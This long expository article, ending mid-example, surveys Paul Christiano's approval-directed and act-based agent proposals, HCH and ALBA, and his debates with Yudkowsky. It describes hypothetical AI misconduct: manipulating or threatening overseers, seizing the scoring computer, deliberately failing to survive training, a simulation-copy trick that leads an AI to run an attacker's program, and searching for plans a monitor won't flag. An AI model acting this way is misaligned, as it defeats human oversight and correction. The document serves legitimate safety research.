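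Random checking can be much less effective than that. Christiano's example is a system that must work out whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check its answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and sees whether the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one half at random and repeats the process until only one number is left, and checks by hand whether that number is prime. If the system is wrong only about the number 1, its answers can all be consistent and the total will still be wrong. The check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 tries. He concluded that overseers need a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to surprise the learner. B can do this in the protocol, provided it knows which cases those are.

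People also can't collect one big set of scores and reuse it. Christiano noted in *Efficient feedback* that a learner gives different answers as it changes, so people have to keep scoring new ones. He thought this need for continual scoring was a particularly hard constraint for AI control.

### Explicability, efficacy and soundness

Christiano hoped the protocol would work if three conditions held. The first, which he called explicability, is that AI systems have to be nearly as good at explaining why they want to do something as they are at choosing what to do. An explanation can take longer than the choice did, but it has to be rigorous enough for someone to tell correct actions from incorrect ones. The systems also have to be able to learn good behaviour from feedback on their explanations alone. Christiano called this "a tall order". It is much easier to train a drone on how well it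 flies than to build one that can explain why a particular motor command was right.

Christiano used "efficacy" to mean that the operator, with her assistants, can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. She can train her assistants however she likes, but together they have to learn to judge explanations without outside feedback on whether they are right. This is a stronger requirement than the trivial sense in which a person with an AI is always as smart as the AI, since she can do whatever it recommends.

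Soundness means that A can't learn to find actions that are bad but survive all criticism. For example, no proposal should damage the operator's judgement or her software just because she looks at it. Running the protocol shows people which attacks work, so they can fix those weaknesses. But this doesn't help against an attack that is catastrophic the first time it succeeds.

The conditions of explicability and efficacy are almost trivial if the operator can let the AI do the task and then score the result. They matter when she can't tell whether the AI succeeded, when the task takes a very long time, or when letting the AI try would give it a chance to interfere with the scoring. These are also the cases where it is hardest to find out whether the conditions hold.

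Christiano considers how explicability might fail in *Challenges for safe AI from RL*. An AI could learn to describe the world in concepts that no human has. A person could often still judge its plans, because people can trust a prediction without understanding every variable behind it. Judging them becomes much harder if the AI's internal reasoning contains no useful prediction beyond "This plan will be awesome." In the worst case, people can't understand the best plan, how the AI arrived at it, or why it is safe, and no AI they can understand can make it safe. Christiano thought this was unlikely but had no compelling argument against it.

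### Manipulation and the watchdog

The protocol rewards A for high scores. A can get them by making good proposals, but it could also exploit the operator's biases, threaten to retaliate if she gives it a low score, or take over the computer that records the scores. B or an assistant might be able to expose a lie before she gives a score, but they can't help if an attack succeeds before she consults them.

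An earlier version of the protocol had a filter to deal with this. Before consulting A or B, the operator would run their output past a slightly less intelligent algorithm, C, which Christiano called a watchdog. He hoped that C's limitations would make it safer. But C reads what A and B write, so they might pass it an attack that it could never have invented. C's limitations are therefore a poor guide to what it might do. Christiano removed the filter, since B or another approval-directed agent could do the same job, and called the episode a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

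Christiano's main defence was that pointing out a possible attack should be easier than carrying it out. If so, a weaker AI could warn people about a stronger one. An even more limited AI could check the warnings, and so on down to one that people can safely judge. A warning has to identify a weakness but doesn't have to explain how the attack works. Christiano was optimistic mainly because he hadn't encountered any possible errors that were harder to point out than to exploit. This is weak evidence about systems much smarter than he was. The problem with the watchdog also seems to apply here, because a weak AI that checks a stronger one still has to read what the stronger one writes.

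He also suggested arguments in which one AI has more time or information than its opponent but has to defend an obviously false claim. If that AI wins, it reveals a flaw without doing much damage. A good episodic learner wouldn't lose on purpose to save its trick for later, because it tries to do well in each round separately.

But training might not produce a learner like that. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve challenges by letting each person have one child for every challenge solved. These humans could evolve to care about many other things, and if they found out about the arrangement, they might give a wrong answer on purpose to escape. Similarly, a training process that keeps whatever performs well might keep a model that performs well only to survive. Christiano proposes to continue scoring after release, so that every time such a model fails and gets a low score,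 training favours an honest competitor. This limits how often the model can fail, but not how much harm one failure does, so the rest of the system must be able to withstand a few failures.

### Agents that suspect a simulation

A stranger problem is that the agent might doubt that its operator is real. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano describes an AI that does tasks by predicting what its user would do. The user personally does a random 1% of the tasks. He says the same argument applies to approval-directed agents.

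The AI reads a message urging it to run a program called P. According to the message, P will create *N* exact copies of the AI. Whenever a copy tries to consult the user, a different program will answer in the user's place, and that program responds to this message by running P. The message also says there is a small probability *ε* that someone has already attacked the computer in this way and P is already running.

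The real user would obviously discard the message. But the AI is predicting whoever will actually answer, so it has to estimate whether it is the original or one of the copies. If it runs P with probability *p*, the probability that anyone creates the copies is

*q* = *ε* + *p* − *εp*

There are then *qN* copies on average, and one original. If the AI treats itself as equally likely to be any of them, it is a copy with probability *qN*/(*qN* + 1), and it runs P with the same probability.

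Suppose, for illustration, that *ε* is one in a million and *N* is 100 million. If the AI starts certain that it won't run P, then *q* is one in a million, which still gives 100 expected copies for one original. So the AI thinks it is a copy with probability 100/101, or about 99%. This makes it likely to run P, which makes the copies more likely to exist, and *p* ends up extremely close to 1. The AI runs P even though nobody may have created any copies beforehand.

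An AI that ignored the possibility of being in a simulation would discard the message, but it is hard to know whether training would produce such an AI. Patrick LaVictoire, who discussed the problem with Christiano, pointed out that the problem is especially likely to arise in systems with competing learners, because they already contain an adversary with a reason to set up such simulations.

Christiano considered several ways to deal with this. Developers could train many copies on other machines and then delete them, so that the AI learns to expect to be on the real machine. However, an attacker might be able to simulate the whole training process. A large group of similar systems could also share feedback. If a million failed at once and each had a 1% chance of review, people would correct about 10,000, and the rest could learn from those corrections.

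Another option is to have a second AI call in the user whenever it sees even a one-in-a-million chance that the user would judge an action to be a critical failure. (Christiano also calls this AI a watchdog, but unlike C, which filters messages, it chooses cases for review.) This second AI might also believe that it is almost certainly in a simulation. It only has to assign a probability of about one in a million to not being in one, which is roughly the chance of getting heads 20 times in a row.

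He thought the most promising solution was to build systems that understand they might have simulated copies and don't change their behaviour because of it. He saw no way to reliably rule out the problem, but he would have been surprised if it proved central to AI control. He expected even fairly weak systems to show signs of the problem long before it could cause a catastrophe.

### Could anyone have built it?

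Christiano emphasised that the protocol corresponded to "code we could literally write today", which he considered unusual for a proposal meant to work with much more capable systems. The six steps can indeed be written as a short program that makes a random choice, passes a proposal to B, notifies the operator and records her scores.

The hard part is writing A and B. Christiano described this as a hard instance of an extremely common kind of problem, and said existing techniques wouldn't handle it very well. B has to predict whether a careful person would object to a proposed action, and the assistants have to help that person weigh the arguments. No learning system in 2015 could do this except for very simple actions.

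He admitted that an implementation was "not going to be pretty" and wouldn't match the best existing systems in most domains. He thought making it work would probably mean changing the design until nothing of the original was left. As far as he knew, nobody had studied how people could use one version of a learning system to understand the next, even though the protocol depends on this.

*Abstract approval-direction* makes a similar claim about supervised learning, which Christiano thought turned approval-direction from something very speculative into something people could build. But supervised learning also requires someone to actually do the reflection, because the learner needs the results as training data. The 2014 version could appeal to an imagined Hugh with as much time as he needed, while a trained version has to rely on something like a week of work by a person using existing AI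 systems. Christiano considered it a big open question whether that person would be well enough informed.

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of the protocol in 2015 or 2016, even for a toy problem. A toy version might have shown whether B learns to challenge the right proposals and how quickly the reviews multiply, but it couldn't have shown whether a person with assistants can judge proposals from a system much smarter than she is, which is what the protocol is for. Christiano was right that people could write the code, but that is little evidence of whether the protocol would have worked.

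### Approval for the steps of an algorithm

A and B also need a description of the problem they face and what they know about the world. A network could normally develop its own internal summary during training, but the operator might not be able to read it. For the time being, Christiano assumed that both learners get a complete description. A could also write down useful information or forget part of the history, and the operator could score these actions like any others.

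In *Approval-directed algorithm learning*, from February 2016, he applied approval to the steps of a trained controller with an external memory. DeepMind trained one such system, the Neural Turing Machine, on whether its final output was correct, so it could use the memory in any way that produced the right answer.

Sorting the numbers 3, 1 and 2 illustrates the difference. Ordinary training compares the final list with 1, 2, 3. An overseer who judges the steps looks at the contents of memory and the controller's proposed next operation. The overseer should rate swapping the 3 and the 1 highly, because it moves both numbers in the right direction, but should give a low rating to copying the 3 to a distant part of memory, unless the overseer can see what the copy is for.

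This is a form of internal approval-direction for trained systems, and it could help prevent manipulation for the same reason as in the 2014 version. If an agent started searching for unknown security holes it could exploit to get the maximum rating, an overseer who could see the search would disapprove, and training would discourage the search.

It also requires more of the overseer, who has to know which steps are sensible as well as which answers are correct. Methods that work for reasons nobody can follow will get low ratings. The overseer also has much more to rate, since a task with 1,000 steps has 1,000 decisions to judge, though reviewing steps at random can reduce the work. The controller is still a neural network, and the overseer can't see how it chooses each step.

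Christiano didn't know how to analyse a system built from approval-directed parts, or whether a neat theory of such systems existed. He also noted that common training methods work backwards from the desired behaviour and adjust the network's weights to produce it. In some sense they always optimise outward behaviour, and he left open whether user feedback could shape the internal processes directly.

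## Act-based agents and the dispute over mispredicting people

By the end of 2015 Christiano had written about several ways to train a machine on a person's judgement, including approval-direction. In *Act-based agents*, a post that Arbital reproduces, he grouped three kinds of learner under that name, which he credited to Yudkowsky. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner works out what its user wants in the near term and takes the action the user would prefer.

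All three follow the user's short-term instrumental preferences, or what the user wants done next as a step towards something else. They don't need to know what the user ultimately cares about. Christiano thought this shared feature was the interesting one for AI control, and much of his argument with Yudkowsky was about whether the feature makes an agent's mistakes less dangerous.

### One order, three learners

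One example in these discussions was the order "paint all the cars pink". In a comment on Arbital, Christiano explained that an act-based agent would treat the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. In judging those steps, the user would consider getting the cars painted but also avoiding huge side effects.

Suppose the owner of a garage gives this order, and the machine has to decide how to apply the paint. The owner has always used a brush and has never heard of electrostatic spraying, which charges the paint so that it clings to metal. An imitation learner uses a brush because it predicts that the owner would tell it to. An approval-directed agent estimates how the owner would rate each method after considering it. If the owner would like the idea of spraying after reading about it, the agent sprays. A narrow value learner might infer from earlier choices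 that the owner wants an even coat, clean windows and a low bill, and then pick whichever method provides them.

The three learners also make different mistakes. The imitation learner leaves the windows uncovered if the owner would have forgotten to cover them. The approval-directed agent may choose a method that only sounds good to the owner. The value learner may infer that the owner doesn't mind fumes, because nobody has ever complained about them in that garage. But none of the three has a reason to paint the neighbours' cars, as an agent that maximised the number of pink cars would, although the order literally covers those cars too.

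### How narrow is narrow?

Christiano admitted he couldn't say exactly what separates act-based agents from traditional rational agents. He illustrated the difficulty with a machine choosing a chess move. Its user might think castling looks best, and might also want to avoid losing a bishop, to win the game, to have people respect the research team that built the machine, and to live a fulfilling life. Each of these preferences is broader than the one before, and there are also narrower ones about the individual steps of reasoning that lead to the move.

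If a chess-playing machine is told only that its user wants to castle, it makes that move and stops. A machine with the goal of making people respect the research team might bribe the opponent. The goal of winning the game falls between these two. Ordinary chess programs pursue it harmlessly because they can only move pieces, but a machine with an internet connection could do so by attacking the opponent's computer. The danger of acting on a preference therefore depends on both how long-term the preference is and what the machine can do.

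A preference can be "short-term" even if the user takes a long time to form it. The user could think about the next chess move for a week, and it would still be a preference about the next move.

Christiano didn't know how broad the preferences an agent learns can be before its errors become harmful, or at what breadth a machine can learn them at all. This leaves a gap in his main argument for act-based agents, which is that narrow preferences make errors less harmful.

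### The crater

The argument starts from the claim that a machine needs to know very little about people to avoid the worst outcomes. Even a very crude model of the garage owner predicts that the owner wouldn't approve of being killed, order it, or prefer it. A machine would have to misunderstand people very badly to get this wrong, unless its designers had made a mistake in the underlying framework.

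Christiano pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape in which a massive crater of "good enough" behaviours surrounds the right interpretation. In this picture, designers only have to build an agent that starts somewhere in the crater. Such an agent will do things like ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user's answers will gradually bring it closer to the right interpretation.

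For example, a machine might wrongly believe that the garage owner doesn't mind paint on the windows. It gets paint on one car's windows, the owner complains, and it does better on the next car. An agent with a fixed goal of producing pink cars could understand the same complaint but still treat the owner as an obstacle.

This is plausible for mistakes that leave the user alive, informed and able to complain, but less convincing for mistakes about when to ask. If a machine wrongly predicts that its user never wants to hear about fumes, it won't mention them, and the user may not find out in time to correct the mistake.

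Yudkowsky thought Christiano was too optimistic, and Christiano reported the objection in a comment under his own post. A machine that learns to predict people might settle on the rule that people take and approve of the actions that maximise expected utility. This rule could fit ordinary behaviour well, but the machine's idea of utility, or of how to weigh unlikely possibilities, might differ slightly from people's. In some unusual situation, its version of the rule could recommend killing the user or doing something else irreversible.

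Christiano was not persuaded. A person would find such a prediction comically bad, so he thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to detect that it was bad, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that this might seem easy only because we are humans predicting other humans.

### Sampling and optimising

Ryan Carey, another commenter on Arbital, accepted the crater argument only for agents that choose the kinds of actions humans choose. If a machine samples from the actions a person might take, an action close to a good one will probably be good too. If it instead searches for the action with the highest score, it may find an extreme action that nobody foresaw. As an alternative, Carey mentioned quantilizers, which rank the actions a person might plausibly take and pick one at random from the best-scoring fraction.

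Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of the actions a person might take is catastrophic, and that a flaw in the machine's scoring gives that action the highest score.

| How the machine chooses | Chance that it takes the catastrophic action |
|---|---|
| Samples from everything the person might do | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Samples from the best-scoring 1% (a quantilizer) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Takes the action with the highest score | Certain |

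The machine has the same flaw in all three cases and differs only in how it chooses. The objection therefore matters much less for an imitation learner that samples what its user might do than for an approval-directed agent, which takes the action with the highest expected rating. Grouping the two as act-based makes this difference easy to miss. Christiano acknowledged elsewhere that approval-direction might raise concerns that imitation doesn't, depending on how designers set it up.

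### Users who can keep up

No act-based agent has more foresight than its user, just as Arthur was limited by Hugh's judgement. Christiano called this a fundamental drawback, but he thought it was in some sense the reason the agents are robust. The agents can act wisely only if their users are wise and roughly as intelligent as the agents.

He gave three reasons why this might be realistic. Users can use any available technology, including other act-based agents. They can delegate the job to people they trust, as they already do with engineers at Google. And they only have to come close to matching the machine, so it might be fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that the machine makes in a few seconds. But three days is about 86,000 times as long as three seconds, so people could check only a tiny fraction of the decisions. For the rest, the machine would have to predict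 what they would say.

Christiano thought that this picture, in which people and machines become more capable together, might be the most common positive vision of the long-term future of AI, but that hardly anyone had considered in detail how it would work. In his view, human involvement only had to work until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, by which time all existing thinking about AI would be obsolete.

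### Deference and the problems that remain

*Abstract approval-direction* compares an agent that maximises a utility function U with an approval-directed agent, without assuming a particular training method. The approval-directed agent uses V(*a*) instead of U, where V(*a*) is how good the human operator would judge an action *a* to be on reflection.

Christiano thought corrigibility followed almost immediately from the second design, since the agent switches off whenever the user would approve of that. V doesn't completely rule out drastic actions, but the user would approve of one only if the AI's justified confidence and the urgency of the case were high enough. Christiano argued that these are exactly the conditions under which an AI should act drastically.

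Besides leaving the decision theory open, designers don't have to express values as a single number or decide how the agent should treat infinities and tiny probabilities. The agent needs initial beliefs to reason with, but it won't try to make future AI systems share them, because it leaves that choice to V. Designers don't even have to explain to the agent that it depends on its own hardware, since V would recommend against any action that damages that hardware.

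Christiano thought that proving a system maximised V would give researchers about as much reason for confidence as proving it maximised a suitable U. He therefore didn't see why they needed a better theory of rational agency first.

All of this depends on having V and something that can maximise it. Christiano agreed that obtaining either is a serious problem, and that approval-direction can obscure these problems by moving them into the definition of V or the agent's internal organisation. But he claimed that a goal-directed agent has exactly analogous problems.

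To define V, designers have to specify who "the user" is and what "upon reflection" means. Christiano thought identifying the user was mostly a question about learning. As it learns about the world, the system has to form a concept of a particular person, and its designers have to be able to point to that concept. MIRI was already studying closely related problems for goal-directed agents. Defining reflection is a more philosophical problem, because someone has to say what a person would conclude without their mistakes. Anyone who wants to give a machine human goals also has to solve or avoid that problem.

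Some researchers hoped to avoid both definitions by inferring what people value from how they behave. Christiano thought this would work better for approval-directed agents than for goal-directed ones. A goal-directed agent needs inferred values that apply correctly to entire possible futures, whereas an approval-directed agent only needs to infer how people want a machine to behave, so a rougher inference might be good enough.

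If Christiano was right, designers lose nothing by switching to approval-direction, but they still face the hardest problems. The agent defers to its user only as reliably as it estimates V, and Yudkowsky's doubts were mostly about that estimate.

### Genies and pseudo-genies

Yudkowsky was more interested in another kind of limited AI, the genie. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had used "genie" for an AI that carries out orders and "sovereign" for one that pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, it needs only enough power for that task, and it can stop when the task is done. Describing one safe way to cure cancer might also be easier than describing everything people value. The page describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely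 difficult". But whoever gives a genie its orders faces a continuing temptation to misuse it.

Copies of the long discussion under that page omit the speakers' names, but the two sides are plainly Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. Christiano first said that if a genie relies on people to find short-term strategies with good long-term results, then all act-based agents seem to be genies. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that a genie's users think about the long term themselves and give the genie a short-term goal, while an act-based agent has to reproduce some of this thinking internally to predict what its users would choose.

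Christiano compared the two by turning the genie into the most similar act-based agent he could think of, which he later called a pseudo-genie. Whenever the genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie consults one only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. As far as he could see, the genie's only advantage was that it never mispredicts people.

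He thought this advantage came with a major drawback, since a person has to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision. The burden grows if the person needs help from other genies, which need orders too. Suppose each decision requires help from three genies, and giving each one orders requires another decision of the same kind. After five rounds, one original decision leads to 3⁵ = 243 new ones in the last round alone. A pseudo-genie can replace nearly all of them with predictions.

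Christiano also doubted that a genie could carry out its orders safely without predicting people. To avoid doing harm, it has to know what its user would consider harmful.

Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie could make a burrito when asked, even if it had no idea what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on human society. He thought this genie was plausibly much easier to build than an AI that predicts people completely and correctly. The genie could try to avoid unnecessary effects and report any large effects it expected, so that its user could check them. It would avoid some harmless effects and ask some pointless questions, but it wouldn't need a complete idea of harm. He warned that a naive version might rearrange the whole universe to minimise its "impact". Even so, he thought it more than 50% likely that an AI that predicts harm so well that nobody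 needs to check would be much harder to build than the genie. Christiano wasn't convinced that limiting impact was any easier.

### Which errors are dangerous?

Christiano claimed that machines' errors in predicting people wouldn't look malignant, not that machines would predict people perfectly. A misprediction is catastrophic in the way AI risk researchers feared only if it makes the machine pursue alien goals intelligently. Other errors make the machine temporarily do things that people don't quite want, which is regrettable but no different from other mistakes it might make in its work.

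He used himself as an example. He fully expected a pseudo-genie predicting his orders not to predict any that would foreseeably kill him, except in unusual cases, such as when he had agreed to die. This doesn't require a full understanding of human values or a careful definition of dying. He asked Yudkowsky whether a pseudo-genie would predict such orders and, if not, whether other catastrophes, such as losing effective control of his machines, were much subtler than death. Yudkowsky answered that it would predict such orders.

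As a safeguard, Christiano also suggested training a classifier to flag any instruction that had at least a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection from the user. He thought it would catch most instructions the user would actually object to. But he meant it for checking predicted human instructions, which aren't designed to fool it. He agreed that something might go wrong if a machine searched for plans that the classifier wouldn't flag, and said such a search should never happen. This is close to Carey's point about optimising.

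Yudkowsky also worried that an approval-directed agent might correctly predict that its overseer would approve a proposal that would actually kill the overseer. Most extreme proposals wouldn't win approval, but a powerful search could find one that the overseer would approve by mistake. Yudkowsky expected that whenever he pointed out such a case, Christiano would add another detail to rule it out. If Christiano ever specified a design as exactly as AIXI is specified, Yudkowsky expected to conclude that it would kill its operator. He also expected Christiano to disagree, for reasons that mathematics alone couldn't settle.

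He thought Christiano assumed far too much by treating every fatal outcome as a prediction error. A design that did important things and never killed anyone unless it had a false belief would in principle completely solve the problem of building friendly AI, and he didn't think Christiano had presented one.

Christiano usually answered this objection with internal approval-direction, in which the agent wouldn't search for an overseer's mistakes because the overseer wouldn't approve of the search. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice also lists Christiano's reliance on small actions, each needing separate approval, but notes that Christiano sometimes treated something as large as "help me stay in control" as one action.

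### The weak claim

To narrow the disagreement, Christiano made two claims about a genie that works safely with people and the pseudo-genie made from it. His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie fails catastrophically too.

If every prediction matches what the person would have said, the pseudo-genie gets the same instructions as the genie and does the same things. This holds even for fatal proposals that people approve by mistake, because a real person would also approve them if the genie proposed them. The argument doesn't cover how to build a safe genie or how to make the predictions accurate.

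Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted this in a comment of 31 December, with some qualifications. If the pseudo-genie handles 99 questions with predictions and takes the hundredth to a real person, that person won't remember the previous 99 exchanges, as a genie's user would, and might answer differently. Yudkowsky also required that the pseudo-genie's messages to people not create new opportunities to manipulate them. A smaller qualification was about "mindcrime", the possibility that a machine could mistreat simulated people by predicting real ones in too much detail.

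Yudkowsky mainly doubted that most of the genies worth building would predict people reliably at the most critical moments. Arbital describes an extreme case, the "behaviorist" genie, which might understand the physical world well enough to invent nanotechnology. Its designers would keep it from modelling human minds in much detail, and turning it into a pseudo-genie would mean removing this limit, which was supposed to make it safe.

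He did agree that if a genie could already predict all its orders reliably, designers could probably turn it into an acceptable pseudo-genie with much less effort than building the genie took. This was most of what Christiano wanted from the weak claim. He described removing the human from most decisions as about one step of ten in the act-based approach, and cared about it because it would mean a safe genie led fairly directly to an AI that needs little human involvement.

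### The strong claim and the ten barrels

Christiano's strong claim was that if the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if the real genie also does or if the pseudo-genie makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong. He set aside the possibility that the AI thinks it is in a simulation, which could lead it to make absurd predictions.

Yudkowsky asked who would find the prediction obviously wrong. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the person is astonished that anyone could confuse red with white. By human standards this is a huge error, but it was a reasonable guess given what the AI had seen.

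The barrels stand for parts of human judgement that earlier examples don't determine. For Yudkowsky, these include basic values and the intuitions that make people reluctant to give everything to a blackmailer. Two reasoners can differ on such things and each be content with its own view, so better reasoning alone won't make them agree. A machine might see many people pay small ransoms and predict that they would hand over the entire world if the threat were large enough. People would find this absurd, but nothing in the examples would rule it out.

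This answers Christiano's question about whether human mistakes in predicting other humans are a good guide to a machine's mistakes. But Christiano also thought the machine might notice that it was uncertain, and the barrels don't show that it wouldn't. Under a standard statistical rule (Laplace's rule of succession), after *n* red barrels the chance that the next one is different is

1/(*n* + 2)

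After nine red barrels, the chance that the next one is not red is 1/11, or about 9%. A machine that consults its user whenever the chance of serious error is at least 1% would ask about the tenth barrel. After 99 red barrels, the chance falls to 1/101, just under 1%, and the machine stops asking. So a long run of routine cases can make the machine confident just before an unusual one, unless it has evidence that the next barrel is of a different kind.

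Yudkowsky also worried about small errors adding up. Suppose a genie has its user check a plan in ten ways, and the user has, for illustration, a 60% chance of missing the problem on each check. A pseudo-genie that always predicts the most likely answer would predict ten misses. Each prediction is reasonable, but if the checks are independent, the chance of a real user missing the problem all ten times is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Yudkowsky didn't think this exact case was likely. He expected real people's misses to be correlated, so if the pseudo-genie failed in this way, the genie would probably fail somewhere too.

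Yudkowsky was more worried about a slower version, in which a person would say something important at least once in every 100 rounds of orders. Silence is the best prediction for any single round, but 100 silent rounds would be catastrophic. Sampling answers according to their probabilities doesn't fully solve this. A machine that includes the statement with a probability of 1% in each round, independently of the others, has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of omitting it from all 100. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that someone who had been silent for 99 rounds would almost certainly speak in the last one, so predicting silence again would be an obvious error. He thought a system with only partial knowledge of people might still make that error. There might also be no final round, and things could get gradually worse over a million simulated rounds.

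Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that works well with people could also work with little human involvement, provided that "good enough" predictions are accurate and not just reasonable given the data. That left open whether anyone could build such a predictor. He thought doing so might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level and committing some mindcrime.

He guessed that the argument reflected a deeper difference. He thought that building a smarter-than-human AI that doesn't kill people, and getting it right on the first try, was at least as hard as building a space shuttle, which can explode if one seal is at the wrong temperature. He thought Christiano was less inclined to believe that several seemingly minor flaws would automatically add up to a fatal failure. Christiano agreed that their estimates of the chance of disaster differed, but he attributed this to different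 views of human competence, the speed of AI progress and the nature of the safety problem. He thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research than from different levels of optimism.

### Learning the answers or working them out

Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to those approaches in March 2016, again using the pink cars as an example. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* reports that MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on the problems of building a safe genie. These problems include how to limit side effects, how to ask users the right questions, and how to get a machine to paint one car pink without trying too hard. Yudkowsky wanted people to work out solutions themselves, to make sure that someone had actually solved the problems. Christiano wanted to set up nearly all of the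 problems as tasks for a learning system. For example, a person would reject plans with huge side effects, and the machine would learn to avoid them.

He argued that this turns vague philosophical questions into precise technical ones, since a right answer corresponds to something like a higher reward in training. It also leaves work for people in the future, who will have better learning algorithms. He thought hand-written solutions had a poor record in AI, and even reasoning about probabilities now seemed to him like something machines should learn for themselves. He accepted that some parts might prove difficult and important enough for people to solve directly, but he wanted to find out first which parts those were. He saw how hard each problem is for a learner as an empirical question, and he hoped Yudkowsky would at least agree on that.

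Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody could settle the dispute by experiment before it mattered. If simple learning systems behaved badly, Christiano might say that more predictive power would fix them, and the world might end before anyone built systems powerful enough to check. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky might say that the test problems were too similar to the training problems. Christiano might reply that a superhuman system would generalise better across larger differences, but the experiment wouldn't have tested this.

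Yudkowsky suspected that they also disagreed about how dangerous it is to use a system when nobody understands, even in the abstract, how it has to work. He didn't object to people trying both approaches in parallel.

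## Building stronger overseers from weaker agents

An approval-directed agent's decisions can only be as good as its overseer's judgement, so Christiano needed overseers who could evaluate machines smarter than any person. He proposed building these overseers by combining people with the agents they had already trained.

### Hugh asks Arthur for help

Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a copy of Christiano's post of 21 December 2014, starts from the idea that a weak agent with plenty of time can oversee a slightly smarter one. That agent can then oversee one smarter still, and so on up to the limits of the available technology.

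This requires very little extra machinery. The rating of Arthur's action is the one Hugh would give if asked before Arthur did anything. While he thinks, Hugh can ask Arthur questions. Arthur's answers are also actions, so Hugh's ratings apply to them too, and he can ask Arthur for help with those ratings. The definition therefore covers an endless chain of consultations before Arthur has taken any action.

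In practice, the system would ask the real Hugh to rate a random sample of proposals and train a model on his ratings. Arthur wouldn't help much at first, but it would improve as the ratings accumulated. Hugh would then give better ratings with its help, and Arthur would learn from those. Because the earliest ratings come from the weakest overseer, Arthur would also have to learn to trust later ratings more.

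Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* describes a more explicit version in which the chain has an end. Every answer has a numbered level. With a top level of 5, the system checks an answer like this:

1. The learner answers a question at level 5.
2. Hugh reads the answer and asks the learner as many level-4 questions as he likes.
3. He gives the answer a score between −1 and 1. Half the time, the system adds this score to the training data.
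4. The system picks one of Hugh's level-4 questions at random and checks its answer in the same way. This continues down to level 0, where Hugh gets no help.

Picking one question at random reduces the number of reviews. If Hugh asks ten questions at every level above 0, checking every answer would take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 reviews, while following a single path takes six. But a particular bad answer at level 0 has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being reviewed.

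Christiano thought the key question was whether this process ever "bottoms out" in behaviour simple enough for a person to evaluate alone. It can do so only if Hugh can evaluate each answer using a slightly simpler process than the one that produced it.

### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016 Christiano named the ideal version of this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, despite its many problems. HCH can spread the thinking over many copies, whereas his 2012 construction relied on one simulated person thinking for an extremely long time.

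No real machine imitates people perfectly, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that use real learners. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. This is easier than predicting the ideal HCH, because developers can have a real person consult the imperfect algorithm and record the answer. In another, a reinforcement learner searches for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting the learner.

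Neither system can be more capable than the learner inside it. Christiano suspected that the version with ratings could probably match its learner, but that the version with predictions probably couldn't. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded person gets less out of the system, but the system is more likely to reflect what that person wants.

A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano's LessWrong repost of the article, pointed out that more than one set of answers may fit the definition, and that some may be weird. In the extreme case where Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him, any answer fits, even a false one, because Hugh and the machine agree. The numbered levels avoid this because Hugh has nothing to repeat at level 0.

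In *Capability amplification*, a post from October 2016, Christiano used a similar starting point, an agent that does nothing, and strengthened it repeatedly. He expected the resulting sequence of agents to converge, under some simple assumptions, on something very similar to HCH.

### The ALBA proposal

ALBA, which Christiano published in early 2016, is a way to train agents in the spirit of HCH. It alternates between amplification, which combines many copies of an agent into a slower but more capable decision-maker, and training a new, fast agent under the resulting overseer. In outline:

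1. Start with an agent A₀ that does nothing.
2. Let Hugh spend up to a day on a question, with as many copies of A₀ as he likes. This combination is the first overseer. Since A₀ does nothing, it is just Hugh.
3. Train a new agent, A₁, by reinforcement learning. The overseer scores a random sample of its decisions.
4. Give Hugh copies of A₁. Together they form a stronger overseer.
5. Train A₂ on this overseer's scores, and repeat until the agents are as capable as the learning algorithm allows.

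Christiano split the work into several research problems. Amplification, which he had earlier called "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", has to make the overseer smarter than the next agent. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is learning from many episodes when only a few have scores. Adversarial training involves searching for situations in which an agent behaves badly and training it on them. Informed oversight means giving the overseer enough access to the agent's knowledge to judge its actions correctly. He treated this as one approach to "reward engineering", the problem of turning an overseer's judgement into a good training signal.

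In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) explained why aligned systems should perform about as well as ordinary ones, the standard he had already set for the 2015 protocol. Developers then have no reason to skimp on safety. Otherwise, unaligned systems will gain influence and people will need a legal or political solution.

### One question through two rounds

*Capability amplification* includes an example about whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The questions and quantities below are Christiano's, and the division into two rounds of training is only for illustration.

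In the first round, Hugh works alone. A₁ tries to answer simple questions, such as how much table salt dissolves in a litre of water, and Hugh looks up the facts and scores its answers. After enough training, A₁ can answer such questions in a second. But when someone asks which of two substances is more soluble, it replies "I don't know."

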